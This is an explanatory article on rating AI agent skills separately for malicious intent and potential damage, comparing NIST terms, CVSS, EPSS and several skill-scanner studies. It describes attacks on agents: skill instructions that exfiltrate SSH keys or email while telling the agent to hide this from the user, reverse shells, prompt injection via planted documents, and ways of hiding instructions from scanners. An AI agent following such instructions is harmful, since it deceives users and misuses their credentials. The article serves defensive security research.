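# Scoring AI agent vulnerabilities separately for malicious intent and potential damage

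## What do "threat" and "risk" mean when a finding about an AI agent is scored?

Some security scanners give two ratings to the software that people add to AI agents: how strongly the evidence points to malicious intent, and how much harm could follow regardless of intent. The same software can score high on one and low on the other. Products and standards use "threat" and "risk" for quite different quantities, which makes the two ratings harder to follow.

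An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it take actions such as running shell commands, editing files, sending web requests and logging in to services. It often works on the user's machine, where it can reach the user's files and passwords. An MCP server is a program that gives an agent more tools or data through a common interface called the Model Context Protocol. An agent skill is a simpler add-on, a folder of written instructions, often with scripts. According to the format's website, Agent Skills, the folder needs only one file, SKILL.md, which holds a name, a description and the instructions. The AI company Anthropic created the format and made it an open standard in December 2025, according to an update to its *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025).

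Users can get skills from a marketplace, also called a registry, which is a public site such as ClawHub, skillsmp or skills.sh. Each skill on the site is called a listing. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites two crawls showing that one marketplace grew from 15,082 skills in December 2025 to 73,193 a month later.

Installing a skill means copying its folder to a place where the agent looks for skills. This creates no new account or permission. But once the agent loads the skill, it follows the text of SKILL.md as instructions, in a session that already has the user's shell, files, network connection and credentials. Pandey and colleagues describe this as a grant of authority, not of privilege. The skill can now direct the agent, and through it can reach whatever the agent could reach before. A skill that works against its user turns the agent into a "confused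 deputy", security researchers' old name for a program that is tricked into misusing its own legitimate access.

The format has an optional field where the author lists tools. A newcomer could easily take it for a permission list, but in at least one major agent it loosens control, because the listed tools run without a confirmation prompt and every other tool stays available.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, gives two further reasons for concern in its list of risks, the *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026). Skills mix plain-language instructions with executable code, so checking only the code misses the instructions. The registries also mostly lack the controls over origin that older package registries have. To publish on ClawHub, an author needed a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account. OWASP also cites work by the security firm Snyk in which three lines of text in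 a SKILL.md file were enough to send out a user's SSH keys, which are used to log in to remote machines.

A scanner is a program that examines a listing, an MCP server or a whole agent and reports findings. A finding is one observation, for example that a script downloads a file and runs it, or that an instruction tells the agent to keep something from the user. Some scanners only read the files, which is static analysis. Others also run the skill in an isolated environment and record what happens, which practitioners call detonation. The scores are based on the findings, and their names come from computer security, where the words had settled meanings long before skills existed.

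### Vulnerability, threat and risk in ordinary security usage

The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in September 2012, contains the standard definitions for US government work. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat source could exploit. A threat is any circumstance or event with the potential to do harm through an information system. Risk is typically a function of how bad the consequences would be and how likely they are.

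"Threat" here has a broader meaning than in everyday use, covering storms, hardware faults and clerical errors as well as attackers. NIST gives the example of a server that goes offline, which could be caused by a denial-of-service attack, a malicious administrator, an honest administrator's mistake or a power cut. The damage is the same in each case, but the likelihood depends on the cause, and assessors estimate it differently for attackers and accidents. For an attacker, they consider intent, capability and targeting, that is, whether someone wants to do this, is able to, and has chosen this organisation. Those questions don't apply to a power cut, so assessors use historical records instead.

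Assessors first estimate the chance that somebody starts the event or that it occurs. They then estimate the chance that it does any harm at all, regardless of how much. They judge the magnitude of the harm, which NIST calls impact, separately. The guide prescribes no formula for combining these judgements. So rating hostile intent apart from potential damage is at least fourteen years old and did not originate with scanner makers.

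For flaws in ordinary software, two public scores cover roughly these two sides. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. In its current version, 4.0, a score from 7.0 to 8.9 is high and anything from 9.0 is critical. People often read the number as a measure of risk, but NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the US National Vulnerability Database, says flatly that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." The database's own practice shows why. When a vendor announces a flaw and withholds all the details, the analysts assume the worst case and assign 10.0. A 10.0 can therefore mean a catastrophic flaw or merely an unexplained one, and in neither case does it tell anyone whether attackers are interested. (OWASP's AIVSS, a scoring system for agentic AI, starts from a CVSS score and adds agent-specific factors.)

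The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates something CVSS leaves out, which is how likely a flaw is to be exploited. Its documentation, quoted by CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, defines the score as the probability, from 0 to 1, of seeing any attempt to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Version 5, due for release on June 15, 2026, covers all of the more than 318,000 published entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* argues that severity alone is a poor way to prioritise fixes, because an organisation that fixed everything with a CVSS score of 7.0 or more would have to act on over half of all published flaws, and attackers will only ever use a small fraction of them. The company, whose team helped create EPSS, sells support for it and so has an interest in the comparison, but the distinction between severity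 and likelihood of exploitation doesn't depend on its figures.

CVSS and EPSS are of limited use for skills because both assume a flaw that an outsider might exploit in software its author meant to be sound. A skill built to steal files works as designed when it steals them, so it may contain no flaw. EPSS then has nothing to predict, because it covers what attackers will do to a program, not what the program's author intends.

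### Separate records for malicious and vulnerable packages

Open-source programmers had to deal with hostile authors before agent users did. They install packages from registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python) much as agent users install skills, and the people who track bad packages keep two sets of records.

GitHub, which runs a large public database of security advisories, explains the difference between vulnerabilities and malware by their remedies. Programmers usually introduce a vulnerability by accident, and its advisory lists the affected versions and the earliest fixed one so that users can update. Malware is code designed to do harm. Its advisory lists no fixed version because no version is safe, so users have to remove the package. When GitHub (2022) first added malware to the database, it noted that malware falls outside the usual disclosure process, in which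 a vulnerability receives a CVE number.

OpenSSF's *Malicious Packages*, a shared collection run by the Open Source Security Foundation, separates malice from vulnerability even more strictly by excluding vulnerability reports from its scope. Both kinds of record use the same file format, but vulnerability identifiers begin with "CVE-" and malicious package identifiers with "MAL-", as Douglas (2026) notes in *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API*. One entry, OSV's *Malicious code in openai-agents-helpers (npm)* (2026), describes a package whose name would appeal to people building agents. When the package is installed, a script automatically reads information from a broad set of identity and cloud-configuration files, including the email addresses in the user's code history and the profile names in the Amazon cloud settings. Many of these details identify a person or an employer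 but would not by themselves give access to an account. The package is still classed as malicious, and would be even if the script had taken only one of them.

GitHub also publishes the two kinds of record at different speeds. In *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* (August 2026), engineering manager Ankit Kumar Honey explains that malware advisories, which now cover eight package ecosystems, go out without a human reading each one. For reviewed vulnerability advisories, curators check the package, the version range and the severity before publishing. Honey's reason is that a malware report is "close to binary" and that hours matter when a package is stealing credentials.

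This arrangement has no category for a non-malicious package that has no known flaw but can do a great deal. That gap is tolerable for an ordinary code library, but less so for a skill, which directs an agent that already has the user's access. OWASP has separate entries for malicious skills and over-privileged ones, and the second score exists largely for the over-privileged ones.

### The two scores, and names that mislead

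From here on, a threat score is a rating of how strongly the evidence points to malicious intent. A risk score is a rating of how much damage could follow, whatever anyone intended. (Scanners may also tag a finding with a code from the OWASP lists or from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The code names the kind of problem and not its size.)

These meanings follow Pandey and colleagues, whose study is the fullest attempt so far to apply both scores to the same skills. A skill's threat score gives a verdict of suspicious from 0.50 and malicious from 0.70. Its risk score runs from 0 to 10 and is grouped into low, medium, high and critical. Each finding counts towards only one of the two scores. Three of the study's five authors work at Metano Labs, the company that built and runs the scanner, and no outside party has evaluated it. The study also had no external ground truth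 to check the labels against, so a threat score of 0.70 should be read as a model's rating that reached the malicious threshold, not as a 70 percent chance of malice.

The threat and risk scores are both narrower than what NIST means by those words. The threat score leaves out accidents, and the risk score leaves out likelihood, so "impact" would have been the closer word for it. "Capability" also differs, because NIST uses it for what an attacker is able to do, while in writing about skills it means an action that the skill's contents make available to the agent, such as reading credentials.

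Commercial products add to the confusion. Google Threat Intelligence, which rates files, domains, IP addresses and URLs, publishes a "Threat Score" from 0 to 100 that indicates an item's overall priority in the analyst's queue. Google derives the score mainly from its confidence that the item is harmful (the verdict) and how much damage the malicious activity could do (the severity). A malicious item of high severity scores 80 to 100, and one of low severity, such as adware, scores 30 to 59. A suspicious item of high severity, such as a once-dangerous command server that has been dormant for over a month, scores 29. Google deliberately puts such items just below the adware range so that analysts see them but they don't trigger automatic blocking.

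Google also provides a "GTI Confidence Score", also from 0 to 100, which is a machine-learning estimate of the probability that the item is malicious. It is much closer than the Threat Score to a threat score as defined above. Google's severity is a poor match for the risk score because benign items get a severity of "None" by default, even if the item is an honest program with sweeping access.

The name "Threat" can also mislead in CVSS 4.0, where it refers to a group of metrics. CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity* defines the Exploit Maturity metric in that group as the likelihood that somebody attacks the vulnerability. The author's intentions are not part of the definition.

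| Name | What it measures | Nearest score as defined above |
|---|---|---|
| Threat, in NIST | Any event that could do harm, accidents included | Neither; wider than the threat score |
| Risk, in NIST | Likelihood and impact together | Neither |
| Impact, in NIST | Magnitude of the harm | Risk score |
| CVSS base score | Severity of a flaw | Risk score, for flaws only |
| Exploit Maturity, in CVSS 4.0 | Likelihood of attacks on a flaw | Neither |
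| EPSS | Probability of exploitation attempts within 30 days | Neither |
| Threat Score, in Google Threat Intelligence | Overall priority | Neither; it merges the two |
| GTI Confidence Score, in Google Threat Intelligence | Probability that an item is malicious | Threat score |

### Two invented skills

Reviewers can't determine intent from a list of capabilities alone. Pandey and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical skill that runs a script, reads a local report, takes an access token from the user's settings and sends the report to an outside service. That could be theft or a routine task in an accounts department. They advise the reviewer to check how sensitive the report is, what the token allows, and whether anyone authorised the destination. Two more hypothetical skills, with opposite combinations of threat and risk, show how such details affect the scores.

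Suppose a skill tidies up meeting notes. Among its formatting rules, SKILL.md tells the agent to send a small preferences file to a web address that belongs to the skill's author, and not to mention it. The file contains the user's time zone and favourite fonts. The threat score should be high because tidying notes does not require the transfer, the listing does not disclose it, and the instruction to conceal it is hard to explain innocently. The risk score should be low because the skill uses only one harmless file and one outgoing request, with no access to a shell or passwords. A strict scanner might score the risk one band higher because any outgoing channel could be useful to an attacker. If the author replaced the preferences file with the user's password store, the risk score would rise sharply, but the threat score would barely change because it was already near the top.

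Suppose an honest backup tool copies the user's documents to the user's own cloud storage every night and deletes copies older than 90 days, as its listing says. It holds a cloud credential that can read, overwrite and delete everything in the account. Its threat score should be low, because each action serves the stated purpose and the data goes where the user wants it. Its risk score should be high, because a mistake in the deletion rule could empty the account. So could a hostile update to a package the tool depends on, or a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants in a document for the agent to read and obey. The tool is still not malware, and it may have no flaw that would earn a CVE number. The user could considerably reduce the possible damage by replacing the credential with one that can only add files to one folder. A scanner that reads only the tool's files would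 probably still give the same risk score, because the credential is stored elsewhere on the user's machine.

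## Why is one score not enough?

One score would be enough if malicious skills and dangerous skills were mostly the same skills, or if reviewers handled both in the same way. The first condition can be checked by looking at which skills rank highest when a scanner uses a single score, and the second by looking at what people do after a finding. Both are worth checking because two scores take more work to produce and read.

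### Removal for malice, limits for honest software

A user who finds a malicious skill should remove it and report it, so the marketplace can take it down for everyone. For malicious packages, GitHub also tells users to look for a safer replacement. ClawHub puts skills with a malicious verdict through a takedown process, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work at the OpenClaw Foundation, which is behind ClawHub, and at NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector, one of the scanners ClawHub uses.

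For a skill that has wide access but isn't malicious, Koc and colleagues would ask whether the author has disclosed the access, whether the skill's purpose requires it, and whether a user would expect it. They write that a SkillSpector warning often points to "a meaningful blast radius rather than abuse", where the blast radius is how far the damage could spread. The usual remedy is to narrow the access, as with the backup tool's credential.

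The remedy for one problem works badly on the other. If the user only blocks the web address to which the note-tidying skill sends its file, the agent still takes instructions from someone who wants to deceive the user, and the next version may use another address. If the user deletes the honest backup tool, the backups stop, and any replacement will probably need similar access. Reporting the tool as malware would also accuse an innocent author. With this in mind, Pandey and colleagues withhold the threat verdicts on individual listings, partly because human reviewers have not finished checking them, but they may share exposure scores with the names removed.

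The remedies overlap because limits on access also reduce what an undetected malicious skill can do. A cautious user would therefore apply these limits to every skill, but they don't make a malicious skill worth keeping.

### What happens when a scanner ranks by capability

In the *Claude Code Skills Scanner Benchmark* on ramimac.me, security researcher Rami McCarthy compared eight skill scanners by looking at the five skills each ranked worst. A skill's score is the sum of its findings, with 4 points for a critical finding, 3 for high, 2 for medium and 1 for low. An AI agent then compared each skill's SKILL.md with the findings and judged whether the skill was malicious. It judged none of the 40 hits malicious. It labelled 31 of them "benign true positive", meaning the scanner had correctly detected a pattern that had a legitimate purpose, and the other 9 "false positive".

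The scanner agentguard flagged a portfolio tool for the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken, reporting 378 findings that added up to a score of 1,291. The findings came from financial keywords and the handling of API credentials (the keys a program uses to log in to a service), both of which an exchange tool almost always needs.

The benchmark labels the Kraken skill a false positive, which is debatable. The keywords are harmless, but the credentials are real, and depending on what they permit, someone who obtained them might be able to trade with the user's money. The score wrongly implies malicious intent, though a warning about potential damage may be justified. A scanner that gives only one score can't provide that warning without also implying malice.

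Twelve of the 40 hits were security tools, which contain examples of the attacks they look for. These tools filled all five places on the list of one scanner, caterpillar. The highest score in the benchmark, 12,946, went to a self-improvement skill for agents, largely because it uses ordinary tools to read, write and search files and to run commands.

Part of the problem is that adding up points tends to give long skills higher scores. By this formula, a malicious skill with only one suspicious line, rated critical, would score 4. The ramimac.me benchmark also tested the scanners on three known malicious skills, all posing as finance tools. The scanner agentvet detected all three, while cisco-skill-scanner and nova-proximity missed them all. Yet agentvet's five top-ranked skills were all legitimate, so a scanner that can detect malicious skills may still rank them below legitimate ones.

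These results have limits. The scanners only matched patterns, although some can also use a language model to interpret what a skill is for. An AI agent assigned the labels. The 40 hits are from the extreme top of each ranking, so they don't measure the scanners' overall false alarm rate.

A more sophisticated score has the same problem. SkillSpector uses a language model and analyzes a skill's instructions as well as its declared capabilities. It gave a score of 100 to the skill granola, which openly copies the user's meeting notes to local files using the login from the user's desktop session, and to whoop-central, which handles biometric data and account tokens. The registry judged both skills clean, and Koc and colleagues consider both the clean verdicts and SkillSpector's warnings correct.

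Across the 67,453 skills in the study, SkillSpector raised a warning on 32.7 percent of those with a clean verdict but on only 14 of the 206 with a malicious verdict. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with about seventy antivirus engines, flagged 150 of the 206. A registry that ranked skills by risk using SkillSpector alone would therefore have rated thousands of clean skills as riskier than most of the malicious ones.

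That contrast may be somewhat exaggerated. The study counts a missing or failed scan as "not flagged", so some of the malicious skills that SkillSpector did not flag may never have been fully scanned. The verdicts also came from a language model that had seen the scanners' results, and there were no human labels to check them against.

SkillSpector's score does differ between the groups, averaging 22.1 for clean skills and 59.3 for suspicious ones. ClawHub's "suspicious" label covers over-broad access and poor disclosure as well as possible abuse, so one would expect roughly this result from a measure of potential damage. Warnings about data leaving the machine separate the two groups much less, appearing on 1,196 clean skills (about 2.9 percent) and 996 suspicious ones (about 3.9 percent). Legitimate skills may also need to send data out, as an email summariser does to deliver its summaries.

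### Honest software and the confused deputy

A marketplace that scored only intent would avoid these false accusations, but it would also approve the honest backup tool because nothing in it is hostile. Such cases are common. Pandey and colleagues found that four in five listings at their top two exposure levels had no threat verdict.

An honest author gives only limited protection, because somebody else can misuse the program's access. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the classic example of a compiler, a program that translates source code, at the computer time-sharing company Tymshare. The staff let the compiler write to any file in its home directory so that it could save statistics on its own use, but that directory also held the company's billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The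 compiler had permission to write there, so it did, and the company lost its billing information.

Hardy does not blame the code that wrote the output. That code was correct when the programmers wrote it, and became wrong when the staff gave the compiler a permission for an unrelated purpose. The compiler then had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and no way to specify which to use for a particular file. A reviewer looking for malice in the code would have found none. Hardy treats Trojan horses, which abuse the authority of whoever runs them, as a separate "companion problem".

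The fix Hardy prefers changes the access. The compiler would receive, for each file, a token that both identifies the file and permits writing to it, so a user could hand over only files that the user was allowed to change. (Hardy calls these tokens "capabilities", a different sense of the word from the one used for skills.)

A language model may mistake the contents of a file for a command from its user, which a compiler does not do. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy" because the technology doesn't inherently distinguish instructions from data. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports the NCSC's advice to reduce the risk and the impact instead of hoping for a complete fix. If a system can't tolerate the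 risk that remains, a language model may be the wrong choice for it.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) likewise argues that filtering hostile text without limiting an agent's authority treats only the symptom. It also cautions that limiting authority addresses only part of the cause if it ignores who can influence the agent.

The ClawHub data include a skill of this kind, a controller for Roku devices published by a known OpenClaw maintainer. According to Koc and colleagues, the skill is genuine and fits its stated purpose, but it also accepts commands through the messaging app Telegram and a local channel on the user's machine. It doesn't properly disclose this or clearly control who may send the commands. An outsider who found one of these routes might be able to use the skill, whatever its author intended.

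*Can Agents Trust Their Skills* (2026) examines the case where the skill's author is the attacker. The agent is also a confused deputy in that case, but removing the skill removes the attacker's instructions. When an honest skill reads a poisoned document, deleting the document stops only that attack, and the next document can carry another attack for as long as the access remains.

### The objection from ordinary risk analysis

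One serious objection to separate scores is that risk analysts already count intent as part of likelihood. OWASP's *Risk Rating Methodology*, a general guide for application security, starts from the formula Risk = Likelihood × Impact. Likelihood is the average of eight factors, each rated from 0 to 9, and one of them is the attacker's motive. On this view, a malicious author makes harm more likely, so the threat score would be a rough estimate of likelihood and the risk score an estimate of impact. A scanner should then combine them and give the reviewer one list in order of priority, because a security team with limited time needs to know what to look at first.

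With OWASP's default settings, motive has little effect on the likelihood score. Raising motive from the lowest rating, 1, to the highest, 9, adds one point to likelihood. In the guide's worked example, motive is 2 and likelihood is 4.375, which is medium. With motive at 9, likelihood would be 5.25, still medium. But OWASP invites users to change the weights, so the weakness is in the default settings, not the approach.

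The guide next sorts likelihood and impact into low, medium and high, then looks up the overall severity in a grid. High likelihood with low impact gives "medium", and so does low likelihood with high impact. Better weights would not change this. The skill that secretly sends off the user's favourite fonts would get the same rating as the non-malicious backup tool that could empty a cloud account. A reviewer who saw only "medium" would not know whether to delete the skill or limit what its credential can access.

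Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, had made the general point long before agents existed. They define risk as a list of scenarios, each with a probability and a consequence:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, …, N

Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it would do. They prefer to define risk as probability "and" consequence, not probability "times" consequence, because multiplying makes a rare disaster look the same as a frequent nuisance. Adding up the products pᵢxᵢ gives the expected damage. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* explains that this figure is precise for the chosen scenarios but does not show what each contributes.

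For the backup tool, the list might include a hostile author who steals the documents, an outsider who hijacks the tool through a planted document, and a faulty rule that deletes the wrong files. Evidence that the author is honest lowers only the probability of theft by the author. A narrower credential can reduce the damage in all three scenarios, but it isn't evidence about whether the author can be trusted. The scenarios have different remedies, and a user can't tell from the total which one contributes most to it.

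Unlike faulty rules, attackers also adapt to defences by changing their timing, target or method, which NIST calls "threat shifting". A malicious author whose skill gets caught can rewrite it to look innocent, so an estimate of intent can go out of date in a way that an estimate of accidents does not.

*Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) criticises a similar formula used for terrorism risk in the United States, partly because it neglects how intelligent attackers adapt. *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) points out that the formula also ignores correlations among its factors, which can reverse the order in which it ranks risks. Correlation is likely for skills too, because an author who wants to steal has a reason to write skills that reach something valuable. Pandey and colleagues found no listing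 with a threat verdict and low exposure, so the font-stealing skill has no counterpart in their data. In practice, the second score is useful mainly for non-malicious software with wide access.

The reply works against a single multiplied score but not against risk analysis as a whole. Kaplan and Garrick were risk analysts themselves. NIST ties each threat scenario to a particular source and lets assessors express risk as several values, although those values are meant for different types of impact. An analyst who kept the full list of scenarios would know more than separate threat and risk scores convey, and wouldn't need them. The two scores are a quicker substitute for that list in marketplaces with tens of thousands of skills, where nobody will write one out for each skill.

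Neither a score for the intent of a tool's author nor a score for the possible damage measures how likely the tool is to encounter a planted instruction. Two honest tools may have the same risk score even if one reads only files that the user wrote and the other reads email from strangers, where planted instructions are much more likely.

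## How is likely malicious intent scored?

A threat score is an inference about what a skill's author wanted, which no scanner can observe. It is based on the skill's text, code, network addresses and upload history, and on its behaviour if the scanner runs it. Honest skills sometimes show the same signs as malicious ones, so the weight of each sign depends on how common it is among honest skills.

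### Signs of malice and their innocent explanations

An instruction to keep something from the user is the sign of malicious intent that is hardest to explain innocently. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of two marketplaces that found 157 malicious skills, confirmed by running them. One was an email skill that contained instructions for the agent to copy messages to an attacker's address without asking or telling the user. An honest author might also tell an agent not to announce every routine step, but that wouldn't explain secretly copying someone's email.

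Undocumented behaviour is a weaker form of concealment. Of the 157 malicious skills, 115 did something that a reader couldn't infer from their public description, most often contacting an undocumented network address. The researchers write that "benign developers have no reason to hide functionality", which may be true of deliberate hiding, but honest developers also forget to document things, as the Roku controller's undisclosed control paths suggest. The other 42 skills had no undocumented behaviour of this kind, so a skill can be malicious even when its description covers everything it does.

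Behaviour can also contradict the stated purpose. A skill called math-calculator opened a reverse shell, which gives someone else control of the user's machine and is never needed for arithmetic. Smaller contradictions often come from an outdated description or from library code that does more than the skill needs.

Known hostile addresses are useful evidence because other people have already reported them. But Koc and colleagues report that VirusTotal, which caught most of the skills with a malicious verdict in the ClawHub study, also flagged 1,847 skills that the registry judged clean. A report can be out of date, an address can belong to a hosting service with many customers, and a security tool may list hostile addresses in order to block them. An unfamiliar address that nobody has reported is much weaker evidence, since many programs send usage statistics or check for updates. Attackers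 use such traffic as cover, as when one of the 157 skills sent stolen credentials to an address presented as an analytics service.

Authors can hide text from people while leaving it readable to the agent, for example in an HTML comment or in invisible Unicode characters. But honest authors also use comments to leave notes for each other, and invisible characters can arrive with pasted text, so a hidden order to the agent is much stronger evidence of malicious intent than hidden text alone. Scrambled code can also look like harmless "minified" code, which programmers compress to make it load faster. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, raised the threshold of their gibberish detector from 0.5 to 0.6 partly to stop it flagging minified code.

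Repeated uploads can expose an organised campaign. A single actor published 85 of the 157 confirmed skills, each posing as a different brand. These skills shared 26 identical lines, including a promise that credentials are never transmitted, and instructed the agent to download and run a remote script. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) reports that the security firm Snyk found another party with more than 40 malicious skills built on one pattern.

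Honest developers also publish in bulk. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 125,928 skills through the marketplace Skills.sh from 9,431 repositories (project folders on GitHub), about 13 per repository. Publishing more skills also raises the chance that at least one is falsely flagged. The marketplace's scanners flagged 19.3 percent of skills, but 45.9 percent of repositories contained at least one flagged skill. Repetition is most informative after someone has confirmed that one of the copies is malicious.

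A combination of signs should be stronger evidence of malicious intent than a single sign, but it is easy to overstate how much stronger. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that 58 of their 157 malicious skills both harvested credentials and sent data out, which is more than chance would predict, and they argue that the pairing signals intent. Their calculation left out honest skills, so it doesn't show how often those do both. Even an honest tool reads a credential and sends it somewhere when it logs in to an online service.

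### Why a mismatch is weak evidence

Unit 42's *Trust No Skill* shows how common one of these signs is. Unit 42 is the research group of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection for AI agents. Unit 42 compares what a skill declares with what it does, using a fixed list of 29 capabilities such as reading files or sending network traffic. One set of tools extracts the declared capabilities from the skill's metadata and descriptions, and another extracts the actual ones from its code and instructions, without running them. Any difference counts as a mismatch, including a permission that the skill declares but never uses.

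Of the 49,943 skills that Unit 42 scanned, 80.0 percent had at least one mismatch. Bayes' rule then limits how much a mismatch alone can reveal:

P(malicious | mismatch) = P(mismatch | malicious) × P(malicious) / P(mismatch) ≤ P(malicious) / 0.80

Even if every malicious skill had a mismatch, a skill with a mismatch would be only 1.25 times as likely to be malicious as a skill picked at random. If 2 in 1,000 skills were malicious, at most 2.5 in 1,000 skills with a mismatch would be malicious.

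Unit 42 then classified 163,754 individual mismatches by cause. It attributed 81.1 percent to developer oversight, led by documentation errors, and 18.9 percent to adversarial intent. The share it judged adversarial varied widely by type of mismatch: 96 percent for undeclared attempts to manipulate the agent's instructions, 56 percent for credentials, 37 percent for network access and 10 percent for file access. Reading a file and sending data are both ordinary on their own, but an undeclared sequence that reads a secret, encodes it and sends it out is much more suspicious. Unit 42 found multi-stage sequences it considered adversarial in about 5.0 percent of the skills.

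These percentages depend on judgements about intent. A rule engine decided about two-thirds of the cases, and a language model decided the rest. The model was Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026), the research paper behind the post. Unit 42 calls the flagged skills candidates for review and didn't confirm them by running them. The 80 percent figure is more reliable because it doesn't require judging anyone's motives.

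### A threat score step by step

*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the more explicit methods for turning such evidence into a number. The system first searches a skill's files with 58,674 pattern-matching rules. An AI agent then tries out the skill in an isolated container for up to 300 seconds, with instructions to skip anything harmful and record what it skipped. Finally, a group of language models reviews all the evidence and gives a verdict.

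The second stage produces its own score, from 0 to 100. Each suspicious pattern starts with a base score of 40, 70 or 100 for low, medium or high severity. The system multiplies this by a factor for evidence quality and, for some types of evidence, applies an upper or lower limit. The last three columns below follow from the published values.

| Evidence for the pattern | Factor | Limit | Low | Medium | High |
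|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security-related talk with no concrete source | 0.45 | at most 25 | 18 | 25 | 25 |
| Weak supporting evidence, not seen at runtime | 0.50 | at most 25 | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| Apparent intent, not executed and poorly sourced | 0.55 | at most 30 | 22 | 30 | 30 |
| Intent traced to a specific instruction, command or piece of code | 0.70 | none | 28 | 49 | 70 |
| Dangerous command found in the skill but blocked | 0.85 | at least 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
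| Behaviour seen when the skill ran | 1.00 | none | 40 | 70 | 100 |
| Behaviour seen and supported by several independent records | 1.15 | none | 46 | 80.5 | 100 |

The low limits at the top of the table keep the system from treating its own agent's remarks as proof. If the agent reports that it refused to send credentials, that isn't evidence that the skill sent any. The report counts for more if the system can trace the request to a line in SKILL.md.

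The system then combines the patterns:

S = min(100, e_max + 0.1 × (sum of the other scores) + B)

Here e_max is the highest pattern score, and B is a bonus of 0, 5, 10 or 15 for independent groups of evidence. Suppose a skill has two patterns, both traced to specific lines, one of medium severity and one of low. They score 49 and 28. Only a tenth of the lower score counts, so the total is 49 + 2.8 = 51.8 before any bonus. A total of 35 or more counts as malicious at this stage. This weighting makes it harder for a long list of minor findings to outweigh one serious finding than it is with the point totals of the ramimac.me benchmark. Truong-Le and colleagues had good reason to avoid such totals, because in their tests the general-purpose scanner YARA raised an average of 106 alerts on benign skills and 60 on malicious ones.

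The score is meant to measure intent, but the base score also depends on potential damage. When the evidence is of the same quality and traced to a specific line, a low-severity pattern scores 28 and a high-severity one scores 70. Without a bonus, 28 is below the threshold and 70 is well above it. If the system rated secretly uploading a user's favourite fonts as low severity, a skill that did this could pass while one with equally clear instructions to steal passwords failed, even though both authors set out to deceive the user.

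This has some justification, because the researchers define high severity in the first-stage rules partly as behaviour that benign software rarely shows, and that rarity is real evidence of intent. But a single severity level can't separate rarity from damage, and either can occur without the other. A backup tool that deletes old files, for example, does something damaging that isn't rare.

Truong-Le and colleagues describe the score as "not a calibrated probability of maliciousness". They didn't test how other factors or limits would change the results.

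The language models can override this number in the final stage. The skill research-lookup scored 27.5, below the threshold, yet its final verdict was malware with a score of 92. Its instructions include a command that downloads a vendor's installer and runs it immediately, and its code sends an API key to the service the key is for. The system's report labeled the installation command benign in one finding and remote code execution in another. The researchers count the verdict as a false positive.

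Evidence from running the skills still helped considerably. On a test set of 80 malicious and 60 benign skills, the language models caught 54 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 21 benign ones when given only the skills' contents. With runtime evidence added, they caught 63 and wrongly flagged 5. The full system caught 68 and also wrongly flagged 5.

### Labels that leave room for doubt

A dataset can also record intent as a category instead of a number. *Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines 13 public sources into a benchmark for testing detectors and gives each of the 182,699 records one of five intent labels.

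| Label | Records | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 8,779 | The source supports a claim of intentional malicious or unauthorised behaviour |
| Vulnerable | 1,451 | The source reports a weakness, without enough evidence of intent |
| Harmful or dual-use | 139 | The case could facilitate harm but isn't treated as intentionally malicious |
| Benign | 142,490 | The source presents the record as normal or safe |
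| Uncertain | 29,840 | The signal is suspicious or ambiguous, or comes only from a scanner |

The researchers chose the most cautious label that each source could support. In one source, even records that a scanner had labelled "malicious" went into the uncertain category, because the scanner's label was the only evidence. They recorded the strength and type of evidence separately from the label, so users of the data can see when a claim of malice is serious but poorly supported. A single threat score can't show this, since a middling value could mean either weak evidence or strong evidence both for and against malice.

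The benign label also calls for caution, since only 2,251 benign records included an actual skill and had enough supporting evidence for the main benchmark. The ratio of 8,779 to 182,699, or 4.8 percent, doesn't measure the share of malicious skills in marketplaces because the sources overlap, some records aren't skills, and researchers constructed many of the malicious examples. Of the 8,414 malicious skills that met the benchmark's stricter requirements, only 413 are clearly identified in the sources as coming from real marketplaces or repositories.

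### Why reported rates of malice differ thirtyfold

Studies of real marketplaces report very different rates of malice, largely because they require different evidence before they count a skill.

| Study | Skills counted | Rate | Evidence required | Skills examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 1,619 of 31,132 | 5.2% | At least one high-severity pattern | Two marketplaces, December 2025 |
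| Koc and colleagues | 206 of 67,453 | 0.31% | A malicious verdict from ClawHub's automated review | Latest public versions on ClawHub, May 2026 |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 157 of 98,380 | 0.16% | Suspicious behaviour when run, then agreement between two reviewers | Two marketplaces, January 2026 |

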